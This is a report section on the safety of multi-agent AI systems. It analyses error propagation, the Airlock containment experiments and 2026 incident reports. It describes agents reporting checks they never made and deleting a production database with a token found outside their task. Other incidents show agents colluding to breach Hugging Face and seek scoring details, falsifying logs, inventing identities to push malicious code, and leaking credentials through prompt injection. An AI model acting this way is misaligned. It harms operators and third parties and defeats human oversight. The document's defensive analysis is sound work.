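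Centralised teams therefore made fewer factual errors without completing more tasks overall. The checking probably used computing budget that a single agent could spend on the task itself.

### Contradicting evidence that agents ignored

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how mistakes survive inside a team by tracing 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the median run, this error occurred 18 per cent of the way through. The most common errors, at 42 per cent, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26 per cent were fabrications, such as reporting a check that the agent had never made.

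Some errors could happen only because the work was divided among agents. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Usually the agents had access to the evidence and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

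Other agents were particularly poor at catching mistakes. Of the 29 runs in which a problem was flagged, the agent that made the mistake or its orchestrator flagged it in 17, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. No response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

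These figures don't show how often teams catch mistakes, because the study covers only failed runs. A run in which one agent corrected another may well have succeeded and so been left out. The study also has no single agents for comparison. A language model did the tracing, and no human checked its judgements.

A simple text search showed that in 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Several agents were available, but the whole team depended on the orchestrator.

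None of the 95 runs changed a system outside the test, so they are evidence about how errors persist but not about how much damage they do. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another benchmark in which permissions mattered more. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Without administrator permissions, the agent could have wasted just as much time, but it couldn't have used the administration page to rename the account.

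Errors are easier to find in some kinds of work than in others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that programmers can test software automatically, so they find mistakes quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. In long plans, there may be no correct answer to check against, and an early error compounds over every later step. A team that divides such a plan among its members therefore has more chances to build on a mistake and fewer to find it.

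### Containing a bad entry that agents have already read

A mistake that travels as data can pass through a system in which every permission is correct. The team behind *Airlock* demonstrated this with a smart-home service. A planner writes a schedule for the devices. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and switches a desk lamp. A separate automation agent runs two other devices and never reads the schedule. When the schedule contains a bad entry, it spreads as follows:

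1. The planner writes the entry in a schedule that it has permission to write.
2. The assistant reads the schedule, as its job requires.
3. The entry stays in the assistant's memory and affects its later answers and decisions.
4. The assistant sends wrong commands to a lamp that it has permission to control.

An enforcement layer that checks only permissions would allow all of these steps. The researchers tested an alert that identified the bad schedule 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, typically, 15 of 81 tasks had used bad data and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 wrong commands were still to come, the first of them 7.6 seconds after the alert.

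Airlock's full quarantine pauses every task that has used the bad data. Its more selective "optimized cut" looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that keeps the bad data from reaching the actions the operator wants to protect. In this case, it withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp.

| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Answers based on bad data | Automation commands completed |
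|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Stopping only the planner came too late, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory. Blocking every device prevented the wrong commands but also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong. In this test, stopping the planner's whole team worked exactly as well as full quarantine.

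The optimized cut kept the assistant running, but that was of doubtful value because none of its answers was correct, since Airlock doesn't repair an agent's memory. The researchers had classed answers to users as outputs that needed no protection, so the cut allowed wrong answers. An operator whose users rely on the answers would need to class them differently.

The timing of a restriction can matter more than its method. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule prevented every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock also prevented the wrong commands but averaged only nine correct answers, because their restrictions often took effect after the assistant's first reading.

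Selective containment had a clearer advantage in larger workflows, where seven agents on three sites passed work between teams. Blocking the faulty output prevented further harm in 3 of 54 runs, and stopping the faulty agent's team did so in 15. Stopping everything downstream prevented further harm in all 54 runs but preserved a median of 38 per cent of the healthy work at risk. Both versions of Airlock also succeeded in all 54 runs. Full quarantine preserved a median of 83 per cent of the healthy work, and the optimized cut preserved a median of 100 per cent. In a harder test, where the fault spread as fast as the setup allowed, full quarantine preserved 54 per cent and the optimized cut still preserved everything.

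The researchers then had language models prepare three real meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and inserted a false booking. After the alert, neither version of Airlock let through a wrong lamp command or room announcement. When the false booking entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

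These results mostly concern what happens after someone has found the mistake. The main comparisons supplied an alert that named the right source and counted only the harm that came later. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but those faults involved agents exceeding their authority or their time limits, and an agent can make a plausible false booking without exceeding either. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, something flagged a problem less than a third of the time, so many mistakes might never trigger containment.

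Airlock also depends on a central coordinator that receives records from every site. The coordinator became overloaded with more than about ten agents. In a workflow with 63 agents, its records fell as much as 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs in the overload tests avoided further harm. Airlock can trace data only between agents it supervises. An operator with agents in its own building could install such software everywhere, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

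### Shared models and shared data

Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written programs suggests that a reviewer can't catch a mistake that it would also make. In the example with five agents, suppose the reviewer runs on the same language model as the workers and, because it shares their weaknesses, catches 40 per cent of their errors instead of 80. The 40 per cent is only an illustration, but with it the team's probability of failure rises from 0.049 to about 0.141.

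Using different models is an obvious remedy, though it can lower performance. Kim and colleagues built most of their teams from one model family, but they also tried 13 teams of mixed models in a small additional test on web searches. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

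These scores don't measure how often two models made the same mistake. A weaker model from another developer could lower a team's average performance and still be a useful reviewer if it failed on different cases. The scores also can't be used to determine the share of common-cause failures, which is needed for the earlier calculation for two approvers.

In the meeting-room experiment in *Airlock*, using different models didn't remove a common cause of failure, the calendar that the agents shared as their source for bookings. The experiment used models from several developers, and one version combined two of them. In every run with a false booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. With the model used most often, that happened in 80 runs out of 80, and when the false booking entered through the main planner, at least six other agents then worked from the corrupted plan. Another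 model that read the same calendar would probably have accepted the false booking too.

A reviewer may therefore need a different source of information even more than a different model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a verifier adds little when it has the same information as the worker. They judged that in 74 per cent of the failed runs, an independent reviewer that read the neglected evidence could have found the error, but they didn't rerun the tasks with such a reviewer.

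This advice conflicts with designs that keep untrusted material away from the agent that acts, such as the email sender. A third agent could read both the original message and the draft reply, with permission only to release or hold the reply. It might notice that the customer wrote 3 April. An attacker who misled this reviewer through the original message could delay replies or let a bad one through, but couldn't use the reviewer to write a reply or choose its recipient.

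## Incident reports: where boundaries between units held and where they failed

In several cases in 2026, AI agents damaged or attacked live systems even though no outsider had misled them. They were doing a job or taking a test and went beyond what their operators had authorised. Most of the experiments on prompt injection leave out this kind of failure.

### A domain-name token that could delete a database

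PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, while working on the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

According to Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database*, the agent had a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and the agent deleted it with one command in nine seconds.

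Railway accepted the command because it came with a valid token, which works like a password for programs. The agent had found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explains in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew that it had "blanket authority" over everything else.

PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the agent's authority covered both because it could read a file containing a token that worked on both. A list of the permissions the task needed would not have included that token.

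In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

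MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and stopped some customers' business. The deletion also made the volume's backups look unavailable. Railway, which keeps its own offsite copies for disasters, eventually recovered the data.

A token limited to the staging environment would have kept the agent away from the production volume. But PocketOS presumably needed to change the domains of its live service. Railway's narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token limited to production could probably still have deleted the database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, or a rule that somebody else must confirm a deletion. The 48-hour delay gives less protection than either because it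 works only if somebody notices the deletion in time, though here the outage would have made it easy to notice.

Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what it did, so the agent's reasons are uncertain. The token's scope and the lack of a delay are more certain because Railway confirms both, against its own interest.

### Isolated agents with a shared package service

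In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own isolated environment without direct internet access.

The agents did share a service that OpenAI ran so that they could install software packages without contacting the public internet. The service didn't separate its users' activity, so an agent could see traces of other agents' downloads and leave messages for them using only the ordinary permission to install packages.

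Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

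The isolation kept the agents on separate machines, but each had much the same tools, which makes this a case of authority replication. The shared package service gave the agents a way to cooperate, and it also had connections to the outside that they lacked. OpenAI reports that agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet.

Cooperation made the agents more capable. One found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the rest. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but could teach the group something. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone, but it didn't test this and says some of the coordination may have been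 a distraction. Even so, Spera's test, which pools the capabilities of all a group's members, would have described the danger better than a check of each agent's environment.

The agents also shared a reason to misbehave. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly looked for another way, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

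OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately. OpenAI's setup made no such check.

Agents did little to restrain one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their reasoning showed that they were generally inclined to help their peers. Requiring one such agent to approve another's actions would have added very little protection.

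The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, though OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

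Some boundaries held during the same attack. One agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a single Hugging Face server. The agent could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents that found more powerful credentials got much further. Other agents took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base, but Modal reports that its own platform and the isolation around the customer stayed intact. In these instances, the damage depended more on what each stolen credential or captured program could do than on the skill of the agent using it.

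### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. In May, agents in training began leaving requests for one another in the package service, and an internal team noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

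The service then failed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it. Many agents had used the same credential for the service, and OpenAI removed that credential from new runs. This was a reasonable application of least privilege, but the agents still shared a service, and they were exchanging messages again by 8 July.

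OpenAI has since removed the service from this research environment. It is also adding two independent layers of network control around its riskier workloads and prohibiting transitive internet access (reaching the internet through another system). This prohibition limits an agent's authority, while the original ban on direct connections limited only its permissions.

A design like the fetch stage in L3M could go further. A separate program would collect the packages in advance and give each agent its own read-only copy, so the agents would have no shared place to write. They also couldn't install a package nobody had foreseen. Even this design might not have been enough, because two agents also broke through the isolation around their own environments.

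OpenAI also argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the model reviewer from Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that it checked. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made these claims after the event, and METR's investigation didn't cover safeguards. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders let the run continue.

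### A maintainer who refused the code

In the same month, agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to add malicious code to a public software project. They failed because they could propose a change but not accept it.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks that the agents had to break into. AISI had given the agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

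In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted its code to an open-source project on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to include it. The agent looked up the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused to approve the code.

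This is separation of duty. The agent used false identities to try to look like several parties, but these identities could only add pressure, because their approval did not count. A project that accepted any change backed by two registered accounts would have been much easier to fool, because the agent could have supplied both.

The approval rule protected only the project. The agent also sent files and messages directly to people, which required no maintainer's approval, to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

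AISI found no real-world harm, but it describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on people being vigilant. One maintainer's refusal can't establish how reliable maintainers are. Anthropic's paid testers, who could also refuse, let most of the dangerous commands through. Some of the difference may be because the maintainer was judging a stranger's code, while the testers were judging an assistant they had been working with.

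AISI's isolation of its own systems also held, but this is weak evidence because, as AISI notes, no agent tried to break out. The agents had no need to, since they could already reach the internet, and they also used it to communicate. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these, which shows that separate virtual machines don't isolate agents that can all read and write on the same public website.

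The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans finer controls on internet access, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. If the agents mainly needed tools, AISI could have let them download from a list of approved sites and kept them from posting anywhere. This would have prevented both the false identities and the messages to later agents. However, the test was meant to match a human attacker's abilities, and agents restricted in this way would have matched them less closely.

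### Anthropic's account of its own boundaries

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes how the company tries to limit the damage from agent failures in its commercial products. Anthropic puts most of its effort into restricting what an agent can do rather than supervising what it does, partly because users approve nearly all permission prompts. When Claude Code gained a sandbox that confined file writes to the project's folder and blocked network access by default, the number of prompts fell by 84 per cent because the agent could do more without asking.

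Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders its user has selected. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The user's files can be read-only, fully writable, or writable but protected from deletion. PocketOS's token didn't distinguish between these levels of access.

A test in February 2026 shows why Anthropic doesn't rely on the model's judgement. A researcher on an internal red team tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so nothing about them looked unusual to the model. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the leak.

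Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the documents still got out. Anthropic now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credential. If outsiders can have accounts at a permitted address, the list of permitted destinations has to specify whose account receives the data.

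Anthropic found that established tools such as virtual machines held up, while the software it had written around them failed. But the virtual machine also kept out customers' security software, which therefore could not monitor the agent. In the first version, the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and left inside only the code that the agent runs.

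Anthropic sees a tradeoff in systems with several agents. A sub-agent can read untrusted material and return only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts that output more than the original material, an attacker who misleads the sub-agent gains influence. Peters-Gill and colleagues' boundary laundering is an example.

Anthropic chose which failures to describe and gives no figures for how often its boundaries hold in ordinary use, so its account is more informative about design choices than about success rates.

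### What case reports can establish

A single case is enough to prove that something can happen. Before May 2026, OpenAI's engineers could reasonably have seen a package service as only a source of packages. Cases like this can add missing entries to lists such as Muruaga's forbidden combinations.

The incident reports are weak evidence about how well separation works, because they have no comparison group. Nobody ran the same ExploitGym tasks with a separate package service for each agent. Nobody tested PocketOS's agent with a narrower token either, and it might have responded by looking for another one.

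Incident reports leave out most of the failures that a boundary contained, because people rarely report an agent that tried a forbidden action and got an error message. Suppose separation stopped nine in ten harmful failures, and separated systems were ten times as common as single agents with full permissions. If both kinds of system otherwise failed equally often, they would produce the same number of incidents, and someone counting only incidents would conclude that separation made no difference.

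AISI's report is a partial exception because it includes runs in which nothing went wrong. The figures imply that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from a hard task with the usual filters turned off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Willison also quotes AISI's technical report on the uncertainty over whether the model recognised its targets as real people.

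The records can be unreliable too. The agents in the OpenAI case researched ways to falsify the logs of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that any important redactions are marked. An auditing unit like the one in Jing's design needs a log that the other units can't write to.

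METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR answered the question about collusion in its own investigation, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how effective the safeguards and planned changes were.
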